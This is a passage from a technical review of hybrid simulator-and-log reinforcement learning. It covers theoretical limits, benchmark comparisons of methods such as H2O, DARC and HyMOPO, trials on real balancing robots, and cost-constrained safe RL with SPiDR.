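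Jiang's last theorem matters most for hybrid training. If the real data is chosen independently of the simulator, no algorithm can keep the number of real runs within a polynomial in k, H and 1/ε, even when the simulator is optimistic. The proof uses a row of slot machines, one of which pays best. For every pair of machines, Jiang constructs a simulator in which those two are the most rewarding. If a small dataset were enough for each simulator, we could use the same few datasets to compare every pair and find the best machine. The number of plays would then grow only logarithmically with the number of machines, which contradicts a known lower bound.

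A fixed log normally falls under this theorem, because people record it before anyone knows what the simulator gets wrong. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a few simulator errors can be corrected with only a little logged data. Logs can still help, since a large enough log can cover everything, and a log of drivers who already know where the gate is will show its location.

### When the errors are small

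Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar limit for errors that are small instead of rare. Their learner has a log from an environment with the wrong dynamics and can run trials in the right one. They prove that, in the worst case, it needs on the order of

H³ · S · A / ε²

real transitions, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. That is the same order as learning without the log. The result holds even if the two environments differ by at most α in the probability misplaced at any pair, as long as α is at least 48ε/H². With 20 steps and ε = 1/48, an α of 0.0025 is enough.

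This doesn't contradict the simulation lemma, under which a nearly correct source already gives a good first policy. The remaining loss is about as small as the source's errors, so only real data can determine which of two nearly equal actions is better. The limit still allows constant-factor savings, such as those from the control variates in CV-Qmix.

Larger savings are possible if the learner knows something about the shift in advance. Qu and colleagues assume that each pair's transitions are either identical in both environments or differ by at least a known amount, which we can call b. Their algorithm, HySRL, first explores the real environment without regard to reward until it knows every transition distribution to within b/4. It marks a pair as shifted if the estimated difference exceeds b/2. After that it collects real data only for the shifted pairs and uses the log for the rest.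 The number of real transitions is then on the order of

H³ · (number of shifted pairs)/ε² + H² · S² · A/(σb)²

The second term is the number of trials needed to find the shifted pairs, and σ measures how easily the learner can reach the pair that is hardest to reach. If finding the shifted pairs would take too many trials, HySRL learns from real trials alone, without the log, so its guarantee is never worse in order than that of ordinary RL.

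For a sense of scale, take a grid with 16 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, with 12 of the 64 pairs shifted and σb = 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

| Permitted loss ε | Real data alone | HySRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 million | 51 million |
| 0.01 | 5.1 billion | 1.0 billion |

At the looser target, finding the shifted pairs takes at least as many real transitions as the log saves. In a test on a grid of this size, HySRL learned the best policy from about a million real transitions, faster than a leading method that did not use the log. It was still faster when Qu and colleagues set b to 0.45 while the true value lay between 0.05 and 0.4, so the algorithm tolerates some violations of its main assumption.

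HySRL's first stage has to reach every state-action pair in the real environment, so hybrid training with a fixed log can't run it. The theory supports estimating where the dynamics differ and trusting the other data source elsewhere, as H2O tries to do. But the guarantee depends on real data from every pair, which a log with gaps doesn't provide.

### When the right simulator is among the candidates

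A different restriction is to assume that the simulator would be exactly right if someone gave it the correct physical settings, such as masses and friction. Domain randomization trains one policy across many simulators with randomly chosen settings, so that it will also cope with the real ones. The offline version first uses a log of real transitions to estimate which settings are plausible. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a version that fits a Gaussian distribution over the settings by maximum likelihood:

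maximize the sum over logged transitions of log[average of P_ξ(s′ | s, a) over settings ξ drawn from the distribution]

The fitted distribution provably converges in probability to a single point at the true settings as the log grows. Under an extra smoothness condition, it converges almost surely (with probability one).

These results require the real system to be one of the candidate simulators. Next states must have a bounded probability density that changes continuously with the simulator's settings, which rules out deterministic simulators such as MuJoCo. Every logged transition must have at least some minimum probability under every distribution of settings the fit considers. The log must also be varied enough that no other distribution of settings reproduces the real transitions equally well.

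In return, the guarantee can extend to states the log doesn't cover. Suppose friction is the simulator's only unknown setting and is the same on the floor and the ramp. Logged braking on the floor then determines the friction, so the fitted simulator is also correct on the ramp, even with no ramp data in the log. H2O's classifiers can't estimate the dynamics gap on the ramp this way, because nothing in their design links the ramp's physics to the floor's.

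The result depends on the simulator having the right structure. Suppose the simulator in the ramp example instead has a single setting for the success rate of both routes. Maximum likelihood then sets it to 0.77, the average success rate in the log. The fitted simulator overestimates the ramp's success rate by 0.27 and doesn't favor the detour, however long the log is. The fitted distribution wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the likelihood here depends only on the average success rate. A narrow spread around 0.77 fits as well as a wide one.

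### Choosing which errors a simulator makes

If no available simulator can be exactly right, developers can still choose which errors to accept. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes the simulator that minimizes

the largest value of |V_real(π) − V_sim(π)| over all policies π of interest

One approach treats learning a simulator as a game. One player looks for a policy whose simulated value is badly wrong, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error.

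The paper gives a bound for the case where none of the candidates fits. Over many rounds, the average value error approaches at most

[γ · R_max/(1 − γ)^1.5] · √(½ · misfit),

where the misfit is the smallest discounted total of KL(real‖sim) that one fixed candidate can achieve, averaged over the policies played. As printed, the formula also includes the real environment's own randomness, so it stays positive for a perfect simulator. We can subtract that part, because it is the same for every candidate. The bound is still loose. At γ = 0.99, a misfit of 0.01 nats per step gives 700 with a largest reward of 1, although no policy can be worth more than 100.

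An example with irrelevant noise makes the case for the new objective clearer. Suppose a television in the background shows random static, and the candidate simulators are deterministic and have limited capacity. Maximum likelihood may favor a simulator that misrepresents the robot's movements in order to predict the static. A simulator chosen by its value errors can leave out the static and model the movements exactly. The paper uses this example to argue that its objective can do far better than maximum likelihood when no candidate fits, but it only sketches the proof.

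That advantage may not carry over to the version that developers can train. Searching over all policies takes too much computation, so the paper replaces the search with a critic, a network that tries to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. In the discrete version, the critic measures how much probability the simulator misplaces, including on the static. If there are 1,000 equally likely patterns of static, a deterministic simulator with perfect movements misplaces 0.999 of the probability and one with wrong movements misplaces all of it, so the score barely distinguishes them. The paper acknowledges that the critic removes the policy-aware part of the objective and can make it overly conservative.

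The critic's guarantee also depends on coverage:

largest value error ≤ [γ · R_max/(1 − γ)] · κ · ½ · (simulator's loss + critic's error)

The constant κ is the largest ratio between a policy's discounted number of visits to a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data. In the ramp example, a policy that always takes the ramp has a κ of 10 if the ramp makes up 10% of the log, and 1,000 if it makes up 0.1%. If the log contains no attempts at the ramp, κ is infinite and the guarantee is void.

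In the paper, a policy that looks for the simulator's errors collects new data to lower κ. Its reward at each step is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next states. If values change smoothly with the state, no policy's value error exceeds a constant times the highest total reward that such an error-seeking policy can earn. The paper calls this a duality, but the theorem gives a bound in only one direction, and the policy that earns the most reward may be finding harmless differences.

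Such a policy has to run in the real environment, and at first it goes to the places where the simulator is most wrong, which for a robot could include the ramp's edge. With a fixed log, nobody can run the policy, so the log's coverage determines κ.

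## What benchmark tests show

The guarantees cover little of hybrid training with a fixed log, so the evidence for these methods comes mainly from experiments. Most of these are run entirely in simulation, with one simulator standing in for the real environment.

### An unaltered simulator as reality

Niu and colleagues tested H2O on HalfCheetah, using the standard MuJoCo version as the real environment and an altered copy as the imperfect simulator. The copy has either double gravity, 0.3 times the normal friction, or random noise with a standard deviation of 1 added to every component of the action.

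The logs come from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline RL. Besides the medium-replay log from H2O's ablation, there is a medium log from a mediocre policy and a medium-expert log that mixes mediocre and expert behaviour. These are the average returns in the unaltered environment over five training runs:

| Log | Simulator error | SAC (simulator only) | CQL (log only) | DARC | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
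| Medium | Gravity | 4,513 | 6,066 | 5,011 | 7,085 |
| Medium | Friction | 2,684 | 6,066 | 6,113 | 6,848 |
| Medium | Action noise | 4,137 | 6,066 | 5,484 | 7,212 |
| Medium-replay | Gravity | 4,513 | 5,774 | 5,105 | 6,813 |
| Medium-replay | Friction | 2,684 | 5,774 | 5,503 | 5,928 |
| Medium-replay | Action noise | 4,137 | 5,774 | 5,137 | 6,747 |
| Medium-expert | Gravity | 4,513 | 3,748 | 4,759 | 4,707 |
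| Medium-expert | Friction | 2,684 | 3,748 | 9,038 | 6,745 |
| Medium-expert | Action noise | 4,137 | 3,748 | 5,288 | 5,280 |

H2O had the highest return in all six tests with the medium and medium-replay logs. Five of these wins are clear. In the sixth, with medium-replay data and altered friction, H2O beat CQL by 154 points, but its own runs had a standard deviation of 896.

With the medium-expert log, DARC had the higher average in every comparison. Two of the differences are negligible, but with altered friction DARC led by 2,293 points. Niu and colleagues suggest that this result may come from particular properties of the log and the dynamics gap, but did not investigate further. DARC learned its policy in the simulator and used the log only to train its classifiers. The expert half of the log may contain fast running, which would have trained the classifiers to rate fast running in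 the simulator as realistic.

DARC+, a variant that also trained DARC's policy and Q-network on the logged data, scored 7,989 in the same test, but with a standard deviation of 3,999. On the other two medium-expert tasks it scored only 72 and 733. Pooling logged and simulated data can therefore badly degrade a policy even when the rewards include a penalty for the dynamics gap.

### How strong were the baselines?

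CQL's return fell from 6,066 when trained on the medium log to 3,748 when trained on the medium-expert log, even though the medium-expert log is twice as large and contains near-optimal behaviour. Such a large drop from better data suggests that the training went wrong. On D4RL's normalized scale, where HalfCheetah's random policy (a return of about −280) scores 0 and its expert (12,135) scores 100, CQL's 3,748 is a score of about 32.

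In B4MRL, a benchmark by Linial and colleagues, learning from this log alone produced much higher scores. IQL scored 94.3, and TD3-BC, which maximizes Q-values while imitating logged actions, scored 84.3. Even after Linial and colleagues hid one mildly important variable from the log, TD3-BC scored 91.4, while H2O scored 34.3 using the same log and a double-gravity simulator. CQL, which H2O beat on medium-expert data, was thus an unusually weak baseline.

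B4MRL also repeats six of H2O's original tests, with three training runs each and H2O's published settings. The original returns are here converted to normalized scores:

| Log | Simulator error | H2O, original | H2O, B4MRL | SAC, original | SAC, B4MRL | MOPO, B4MRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Gravity | 59.3 | 51.0 | 38.6 | 35.1 | 66.1 |
| Medium | Friction | 57.4 | 55.7 | 23.9 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
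| Medium-replay | Gravity | 57.1 | 54.8 | 38.6 | 35.1 | 67.8 |
| Medium-replay | Friction | 50.0 | 49.8 | 23.9 | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| Medium-expert | Gravity | 40.2 | 41.2 | 38.6 | 35.1 | 49.2 |
| Medium-expert | Friction | 56.6 | 18.9 | 23.9 | 65.9 | 49.2 |

H2O's scores in B4MRL are mostly similar to the original ones, except in the last row, but the comparison with simulator-only training differs. With altered friction, Niu and colleagues found that a policy trained with SAC in the simulator alone did far worse than H2O. In B4MRL, the same kind of policy beat H2O with every log. The original SAC runs had a standard deviation almost as large as their average score, so some of them probably failed to learn.

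MOPO, which never uses the simulator, had a higher average than H2O in all six tests on this robot. Its lead with the medium-expert log and double gravity is well within the spread between runs, but its other leads are larger. Niu and colleagues did not include MOPO in their comparison, though a developer deciding whether to build a simulator would want to know how H2O compares with the best method that doesn't need one.

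### More robots and more kinds of error

Niu, Ji and colleagues tested H2O+ on a wider set of simulator errors. Besides the original three, they halved or doubled the size of the robot's thighs, halved or doubled the range of the thigh joints, stretched the torso to four times its length, and removed the stiffness of the feet. They also added Walker2d. These are the average returns over all the simulator errors for each log:

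| Robot and log | Errors tested | SAC | CQL | IQL | DARC | H2O | H2O+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 9 | 4,594 | 5,774 | 5,207 | 5,863 | 6,573 | 6,947 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 9 | 4,594 | 6,066 | 5,605 | 6,054 | 6,896 | 7,187 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 7 | 1,865 | 3,261 | 3,390 | 1,624 | 2,738 | 3,596 |

On HalfCheetah, the two hybrid methods, H2O and H2O+, did better than CQL and IQL, which use only the log. On Walker2d, H2O did worse than both CQL and IQL, even though it also used the simulator. H2O+ beat IQL there by 206 points, which is only about one standard error given the spread between runs.

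The tests leave out medium-expert data, on the grounds that medium and medium-replay logs are closer to what developers have in practice. But the H2O paper had counted medium-expert logs as typical too. Leaving out medium-expert data also removed the log on which H2O had lost to DARC.

DARC's averages combine very high and very low scores. With soft feet and the HalfCheetah medium-replay log, it scored 9,058, about 2,000 points more than H2O+. With the long torso, it scored only 45 on the same log and 724 on the medium log, while H2O scored above 6,200 on both. Stretching the torso changes how the whole body moves, so a gait that works in reality may not work in the simulator. DARC needs a policy that does well in both, whereas H2O can still learn from the real transitions in the log.

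Niu, Ji and colleagues conclude that DARC does well when the gap is small, which they judge by whether SAC trained in the simulator beats the log-only methods. One Walker2d task contradicts this. When the simulated thighs had half their real range of motion, SAC scored 3,845 in the real environment, more than CQL or IQL, while DARC scored 893 and H2O 2,702. The real robot can make every thigh movement that the simulated one can, so a policy from this simulator has a good chance of working unchanged. The gap correction seems to have made DARC and H2O too cautious here, although H2O's runs varied widely.

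The tests at 1.25 to 3 times normal gravity, described earlier, support the same conclusion. H2O did practically no better at 1.25 times normal gravity than at double, as expected, because its gap weights always sum to one. At triple gravity, H2O and H2O+ both still scored about 400 points higher than CQL, but their returns varied so much between runs that this lead could be due to chance.

### Worse than either source alone

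B4MRL covers four ways in which a simulator and a log can fail to match:

- The simulator may have the wrong transition probabilities, as in all the tests so far.
- Part of the state may be missing or noisy. A driving simulator might leave out the gestures of a pedestrian who is about to cross.
- Actions may differ. A simulator may offer only a change of lane where a real driver chooses a steering angle.
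- The log may omit something that influenced both the original decisions and their outcomes, which statisticians call hidden confounding.

Linial and colleagues provide simulators and logs for several MuJoCo robots and for a motorway driving task. Their comparison of hybrid methods covers only HalfCheetah. A hybrid ought to do at least as well as the better of its two sources, because it could ignore the other one. These normalized scores include several cases where that failed:

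| Log | Simulator error | SAC | TD3-BC | MOPO | H2O | HyMOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Friction | 65.9 | 12.2 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 40.0 |
| Medium | Strong action noise | 62.7 | 48.3 | 66.1 | 60.3 | 54.3 |
| Medium | Minor variable hidden | 83.3 | 48.3 | 66.1 | 58.9 | 76.1 |
| Medium-expert | Friction | 65.9 | 84.3 | 49.2 | 18.9 | 99.2 |
| Medium-expert | Strong observation noise | 45.7 | 84.3 | 49.2 | 33.9 | 56.2 |

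In the first row, the simulator alone gives a good policy, and adding a log of random behaviour more than halves the score. H2O's boost for logged actions may partly explain this. In the last two rows, H2O does worse than every method that uses a single source.

HyMOPO, which adds a learned correction to the simulator's next state, did much better. With double gravity or altered friction, it scored about 73 on the medium log, 67 on medium-replay and 97 on medium-expert. It beat the best single-source method in five of the eight tests with wrong transition probabilities. It came close in two of the other three, but not on the random log with altered friction.

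Strong action noise is harder for HyMOPO to handle. It scored lower than H2O on both the medium and medium-replay logs, and SAC trained in the noisy simulator beat both hybrids, whichever of the four logs they used. A learned correction cannot predict and cancel random noise. SAC may have done well because a policy can still learn which actions work best when the noise averages out to zero.

In the hidden-variable test, H2O scored below both SAC and MOPO, but HyMOPO scored 10 points above MOPO. These scores also contradict the benchmark's text, which places both hybrids below SAC and MOPO.

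### When the log misleads

Most hybrid methods use the log as the standard against which they check the simulator, so hidden confounding affects them twice. Linial and colleagues' two-action example, mentioned in the first section, has these chances of success:

| Circumstance | Share of cases | Action A | Action B | Action the operator took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | B |
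| Unfavourable | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | A |

Action A has an average chance of success of 5/12, and action B has 5/18. In a log that omits the circumstance, A appears to succeed 1/4 of the time and B 1/3 of the time, so an offline method would choose B.

A simulator with the correct averages would give 5/12 for A and 5/18 for B. H2O would compare these with the log's 1/4 and 1/3 and find a gap of 0.066 nats for A and 0.007 nats for B. A would then receive about 90% of the gap weight even though the simulator is perfect. The exact dynamics ratio would also lower A's simulated value to 1/4. More logged data would only make the classifiers more confident in this false gap.

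To test confounding on HalfCheetah, Linial and colleagues took logs from policies that had seen the full state, then removed a variable or added noise to the recorded observations. They also collected new logs with a policy that could not see the variable either. Those logs are incomplete but not confounded, because the policy could not act on what it did not see. With a double-gravity simulator and medium-quality logs, the scores were:

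| Log | TD3-BC | H2O | HyMOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 48.3 | 51.0 | 72.9 |
| Strong noise added afterwards | 41.0 | 17.3 | 9.8 |
| Important variable removed afterwards | 46.1 | 34.5 | 35.2 |
| Important variable never visible to the logged policy | 50.4 | 14.1 | 37.1 |

Training in the simulator alone gave 35.1, so with the noisy log, both hybrids did worse than training on either source alone. TD3-BC lost only a few points. It partly imitates the logged actions, which remain reasonable even when the recorded states are incomplete.

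Linial and colleagues attribute the hybrids' losses to confounding. The last row casts doubt on this, at least for the missing variable. HyMOPO scored about the same whether or not the logged policy had seen the variable, and H2O did worse when the policy had not seen it, though with a standard deviation of 11.2. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the missing information itself. Noise also has an effect besides confounding, because it corrupts the next states that HyMOPO uses to learn its correction. The two-action example shows that confounding can mislead a hybrid, but these tests don't measure its effect separately.

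### Results across many tasks

*ODRL*, the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, is broader, with 80 walking and running tasks, 18 maze tasks for a four-legged robot, and 24 tasks in which a robot hand does jobs such as opening a door or hammering a nail. The unmodified robot or maze supplies the plentiful, inaccurate data. A modified version stands in for reality, with friction or gravity at 0.1 to 5 times the original, restricted joints, resized limbs or a different maze layout. Data from each version can come from a fixed log or from an environment the algorithm can run, which gives four settings, including H2O's.

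The benchmark's largest comparison allowed a million steps in the inaccurate environment and 100,000 in the accurate one. No method did best on every task. PAR did best with the walking robots but failed on the hand tasks, where only DARC and a version of SAC with importance weights did comparatively well. No method achieved a meaningful return in the mazes. Ordinary SAC trained on the pooled data did surprisingly well on many tasks.

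In that comparison, using the dynamics ratio as an importance weight often gave worse results than using it in DARC's reward penalty. This also qualifies H2O's ablation, where the ratio made the largest difference. New real data was available in the comparison, so the finding may not carry over to a fixed log.

Lyu and colleagues tested methods that combine a live simulator with a fixed real log on a four-legged robot with severely restricted ankles and on Walker2d with resized legs. Methods that treated both sources as one environment, with an ordinary offline penalty on the log, could match or beat methods that estimate the dynamics gap. Training with a random log rarely led to a meaningful score, and even an expert log could lead to a poor one. Almost every method did well on the robot with restricted ankles, so the task was not hard despite the severe restriction.

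These tests are difficult for H2O because each real log has only 5,000 transitions. Niu and colleagues had warned that H2O may fall behind CQL even at 40,000. Lyu and colleagues kept the logs small deliberately, arguing that an offline method could do without the second source if the log were large. They also describe H2O's gap as KL(real‖sim), the opposite of its default direction. The results are better evidence about hybrid training with very little real data than about H2O as designed.

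### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newest work uses two fixed logs instead of live simulators. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a million inaccurate transitions with 5,000 accurate ones from *ODRL*. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* also use 5,000 accurate transitions per task. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses *ODRL*'s range of errors, from 0.1 to 5 times the original setting, and compares its method with DARA and other offline methods over three training runs.

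A shared benchmark makes such results easier to compare, but the results don't show what happens when a policy can keep searching a simulator for errors to exploit, because a fixed log contains the same wrong transitions throughout training.

In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025), three specialized methods had higher average normalized scores than IQL over 16 combinations of logs from four robots. The paper's own method, DROCO, averaged 80.6, compared with 73.4 for OTDF, which filters data by optimal transport, 70.6 for the contrastive filter IGDF, and 67.4 for IQL. DROCO had the highest score in 12 combinations, but about two thirds of its total lead over OTDF came from one robot, Walker2d.

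The quality of the accurate log mattered as much as the method. Replacing a medium log with an expert one raised IQL's average score from 60.3 to 74.5, slightly more than the 13 points gained by switching from IQL to DROCO. A small difference in log quality between two papers could therefore outweigh the difference between their methods.

*Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) varies the quality of both logs together across five levels, from random to expert. It argues that IGDF and OTDF discard useful transitions because they ignore value. VGDF's designers had raised the same objection to DARC. The paper's method, DVDF, selects data by both value and dynamics. The paper again reports normalized returns.

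### What average return leaves out

These comparisons measure how well a policy performs its task in the accurate environment. The measure is useful because a method with badly wrong estimates usually gets a lower return. But a good return doesn't show that the policy avoided states where the simulator was wrong, or that it behaved safely in those states.

H2O could not have avoided the simulator's errors in many of the tests, because double gravity and action noise affect every step. Its success with double gravity is evidence that it can learn despite a widespread error, which is different from avoiding a local one.

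Even when the simulator's error is local, two policies can reach the same return by different routes. Suppose the ramp succeeded with probability 0.8 in reality, the same as the detour, but still succeeded with probability 0.9 in the simulator. A policy that always took the ramp and one that always took the detour would both have a real return of 0.8. Only a count of the routes taken would show which policy had avoided the simulator's error.

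A policy sometimes has to spend more time in poorly simulated conditions to earn a higher return. In the HalfCheetah test where the action error grew with speed, a policy that kept to accurately simulated speeds would have scored lower. Niu and colleagues did not report how often the trained policy reached high speeds in the unaltered environment.

Averages also hide rare failures. A policy that scores 7,000 in 98 of 100 episodes and zero in the other two averages 6,860, the same as one that scores 6,860 every time. The standard deviations in these tables measure differences between training runs, so they don't reveal such failures within a run. These failures are even harder to notice in HalfCheetah, because its episodes continue after the robot falls. The fall slows the robot, but the score doesn't distinguish a fall from slow running.

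A policy's return in the simulator does not reliably predict its return in the accurate environment. In two of *ODRL*'s tasks, Lyu and colleagues found no consistent relation between the two returns. In one task, VGDF did well in the accurate environment and poorly in the simulator, while DARC tended to do the reverse. A low simulated return may mean that a policy has avoided the simulator's errors or that it is a bad policy.

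*Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to examine the gap more directly. It uses H2O's setting but maps both environments into a shared set of learned variables to measure how they differ and how the difference affects the policy. This measure still depends on a model fitted to the data.

The comparisons in H2O, H2O+, B4MRL and *ODRL* rank methods by return rather than by how often the trained policy enters states where the simulator is inaccurate. Researchers could measure this exactly, because both environments in a benchmark are simulators. They could run the policy in the unaltered version and, at each step, apply the same action from the same state in the altered one. The distance between the two next states is the simulator error at that step. They could then report how often the policy enters states with a large error,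 and compare this with a policy trained without a gap penalty. To test behaviour inside those states, they could start episodes there and count the falls.

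## How the policies behave on real robots and under safety limits

Two trials tested hybrid training on real wheel-legged robots. Each robot stands on two legs, each ending in a wheel, and tips over unless its motors keep correcting its balance. A fall ends the attempt, so these trials give some information about harm that HalfCheetah scores leave out.

### Two trials on balancing robots

In the 2022 trial, Niu and colleagues trained policies for standing still and for moving forward at 0.2 metres per second. Each policy set the wheel torque 200 times a second based on the robot's tilt and speed, and the policy for standing still also used the robot's position. For each task, the log held 100,000 transitions, or about eight minutes of a person controlling the robot.

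In the H2O+ paper, Niu, Ji and colleagues used the same two tasks and a log of 16,588 transitions, which is about 90 seconds of data. Their robot weighed about 12 kilograms and ran on a furry carpet that could sag under its wheels.

| Task and method | 2022 trial | H2O+ trial |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still, H2O | Steady after 11 seconds | Falls within 3 seconds |
| Standing still, log only | CQL loses control at about 12 seconds | IQL balances for over 30 seconds but swings up to 1.6 metres |
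| Standing still, H2O+ | Not tested | Stays within 0.2 metres |
| Moving forward, H2O | Follows the target speed | Falls within 4 seconds |
| Moving forward, log only | CQL goes nearly twice as fast as it should | IQL balances but moves backwards |
| Moving forward, H2O+ | Not tested | Follows the target speed |

In both trials, the robot fell almost immediately when controlled by DARC or by SAC trained only in the simulator. These simulators were therefore not good enough on their own. H2O's results differed between the trials.

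One possible reason is that the second log was a sixth as long as the first. Niu and colleagues had warned that H2O may do worse than CQL with 40,000 logged transitions or fewer. However, they based that warning on HalfCheetah, and a balancing robot with at most four state variables may need less data.

H2O+ kept the robot upright, although it also had only the short log and uses the same kind of dynamics ratio as H2O. A poorly estimated ratio therefore can't explain H2O's falls by itself, unless the value function that H2O+ learns from the log compensated for the poor estimate. It may have, since IQL learns the same kind of value function and balanced the robot without a simulator. H2O's value penalty may also have contributed to the falls, because the high β that worked with eight minutes of data may not work with 90 seconds.

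The floor and the robot's weight may also have mattered. A carpet that gives way adds a hard-to-simulate error to every step.

The log-only methods also differ. CQL trained on eight minutes of data lost control, while IQL trained on 90 seconds kept the robot balanced, so H2O's lead in the first trial may partly reflect a weak baseline. Niu and colleagues ran CQL on the robot with a penalty weight α of 10, up from 2 in their simulated tasks.

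Neither trial tested the robot without the penalty or the dynamics ratio, varied the amount of logged data, or reported how often the robot fell under each method over repeated attempts. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could train H2O, H2O+, CQL and IQL for the same robot and floor, first with 100,000 logged transitions and then with 16,588 of them.

The published rewards from the first trial add little because they mostly reflect how long each episode lasted. The recorded speeds are better evidence of control. Niu and colleagues give the total reward for one recorded episode per method. In the moving-forward task, where a robot can earn at most 15 points per step, H2O earned 116,289 points and CQL earned 59,761. Moving at twice the target speed lowers the reward by only 0.04 points per step, so CQL's total is almost exactly what a robot would earn in 20 seconds at that speed.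 H2O's total would take at least 39 seconds to earn.

### Simulator errors the robot cannot avoid

Niu and colleagues list several errors in the first robot's simulator. The simulator leaves out the real motors' dead zones, which are ranges of small commands that produce no movement. It models rolling friction well but not sliding friction. It also can't match the exact grip between the wheels and the floor, which changes as the wheels wear.

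A dead zone is a particularly troublesome error for a balancing robot, because a nearly upright robot needs only small torques and the motors may not respond to them. The reward also subtracts the square of the torque, so training favours small commands. A policy that responds to a slight tilt with a small torque can work well in the simulator, but the real robot keeps tilting until the command is large enough to move the wheels.

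The policy can't avoid this region, because the robot has to be in it to stand still. A penalty that follows the dynamics gap would mark the upright position as doubtful without showing how to balance there. The policy can learn that from the log, which records a person balancing the real robot with the real motors. This may be why methods that learned values from the log did better than DARC, which used it only to train classifiers. But the standing log was recorded near balance, so it probably contains few examples of recovering from a large tilt.

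Niu and colleagues also plotted simulated and real returns for SAC and H2O, and concluded that a high return in the simulator does not guarantee a high return on the robot. They suggested that a policy with a lower simulated return may do better in reality. They warned against relying on simulators to verify policies for driving and industrial control, although their only real-world test was on the balancing robot.

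### A limit on harm

The methods so far put everything into a single reward. Safe RL usually keeps harm separate, in a constrained Markov decision process. Each state and action has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must

maximize expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the developer sets. Both totals are usually discounted.

In the ramp example, suppose tipping over has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05. Suppose also that the robot tips over on 20% of real ramp attempts but only 2% of simulated ones, and that it never tips over on the detour. A policy that always takes the ramp meets the limit in the simulator, but in reality it tips over four times as often as the limit allows. A cost limit can therefore fail to keep the robot safe when the simulator underestimates the cost.

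If training used the ramp's true tip-over rate of 0.20, the policy could take the ramp at most a quarter of the time. It would take the ramp that often if training still used the simulator's success rates of 0.9 for the ramp and 0.8 for the detour. The robot would then tip over in 5% of attempts, which is within the limit, even though the ramp's estimated value would still be wrong.

A lower value estimate discourages the ramp only until the reward for reaching the goal is large enough to outweigh the penalty, as happened with DARC once that reward exceeded about 3.7. No reward can outweigh a safety limit, but the limit applies to average harm, so it permits some dangerous attempts.

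Good task performance can also transfer to a new environment when safety does not. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, gives the example of a robot that still places objects accurately but exceeds its force limits.

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) trained a policy with constraints for a small four-rotor drone in one simulator and ran it unchanged in a more detailed one. Across 100 flights, the penalty for missing the target velocity differed by only 13.2% between the simulators, but the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle's boundary rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The paper suggests treating obstacles as larger than they are during training. The policy also flew ten of the 100 test cases on a real drone with no intrusions, though so few flights are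 still compatible with a true intrusion rate of up to about 26%.

### Turning disagreement between simulators into a cost

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a safety penalty to domain randomization, which trains one policy across many simulator settings. They start from a form of the simulation lemma for costs:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL/(1 − γ)] · average distance between simulated and real next states

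The distance is a Wasserstein distance, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulators. L is the largest rate at which the expected future cost changes with the state. If the right-hand side stays below d, the policy is safe in reality.

SPiDR uses no real log, so it cannot measure that distance. Instead, it replaces the distance with the disagreement between simulators:

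1. Run the policy in a simulator with randomly chosen settings.
2. At each step, give the same state and action to several other versions.
3. Calculate the variance of each part of the next state across these versions, and add the variances up.
4. Add λ times this sum to the step's cost.
5. Train the policy with any algorithm for constrained problems, keeping the limit at d.

Suppose two versions of the simulator predict final robot positions that are 2 centimetres apart on the floor and 20 centimetres apart on the ramp. The variances are 1 and 100 square centimetres, so the ramp gets a penalty 100 times as large. SPiDR doesn't normalize these penalties, so high uncertainty in one place doesn't make another look safer, which can happen with H2O's gap weights.

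But like learned models, the simulators can agree and all be wrong. For example, if none of them includes the motors' dead zone, the penalty for it is zero. In their theory, As and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the real dynamics are close to the average of the randomized simulators. Their bound on the gap still includes a term for the remaining difference, which adding more simulators can't remove.

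In their map of the penalty for a pole balanced on a moving cart, disagreement generally increases with the size of the action, and for non-zero actions it peaks when the pole is nearly upright. On a balancing robot, the same pattern would discourage large torques near the upright position and give the smallest penalties to the small torques that a real motor may ignore.

### What SPiDR achieved on hardware

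As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The car's cost depended on its kinetic energy when it hit an obstacle, with an extra cost for leaving the arena. The Go1's cost was 1 whenever a joint came too close to the end of its range, because its legs could then collide with each other. The researchers trained the policies only in simulation and evaluated each one in five trials on the real car or ten on the real Go1.

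SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit on both robots. Ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. These costs are averages, so they don't show what share of trials exceeded the limit. As and colleagues do report how often the Go1 fell. With RAMU, an earlier method for safe RL under uncertain dynamics, the robot followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial without falling. As and colleagues think RAMU failed mainly because it trained in a single version of the simulator.

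The extra caution didn't always reduce performance. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target.

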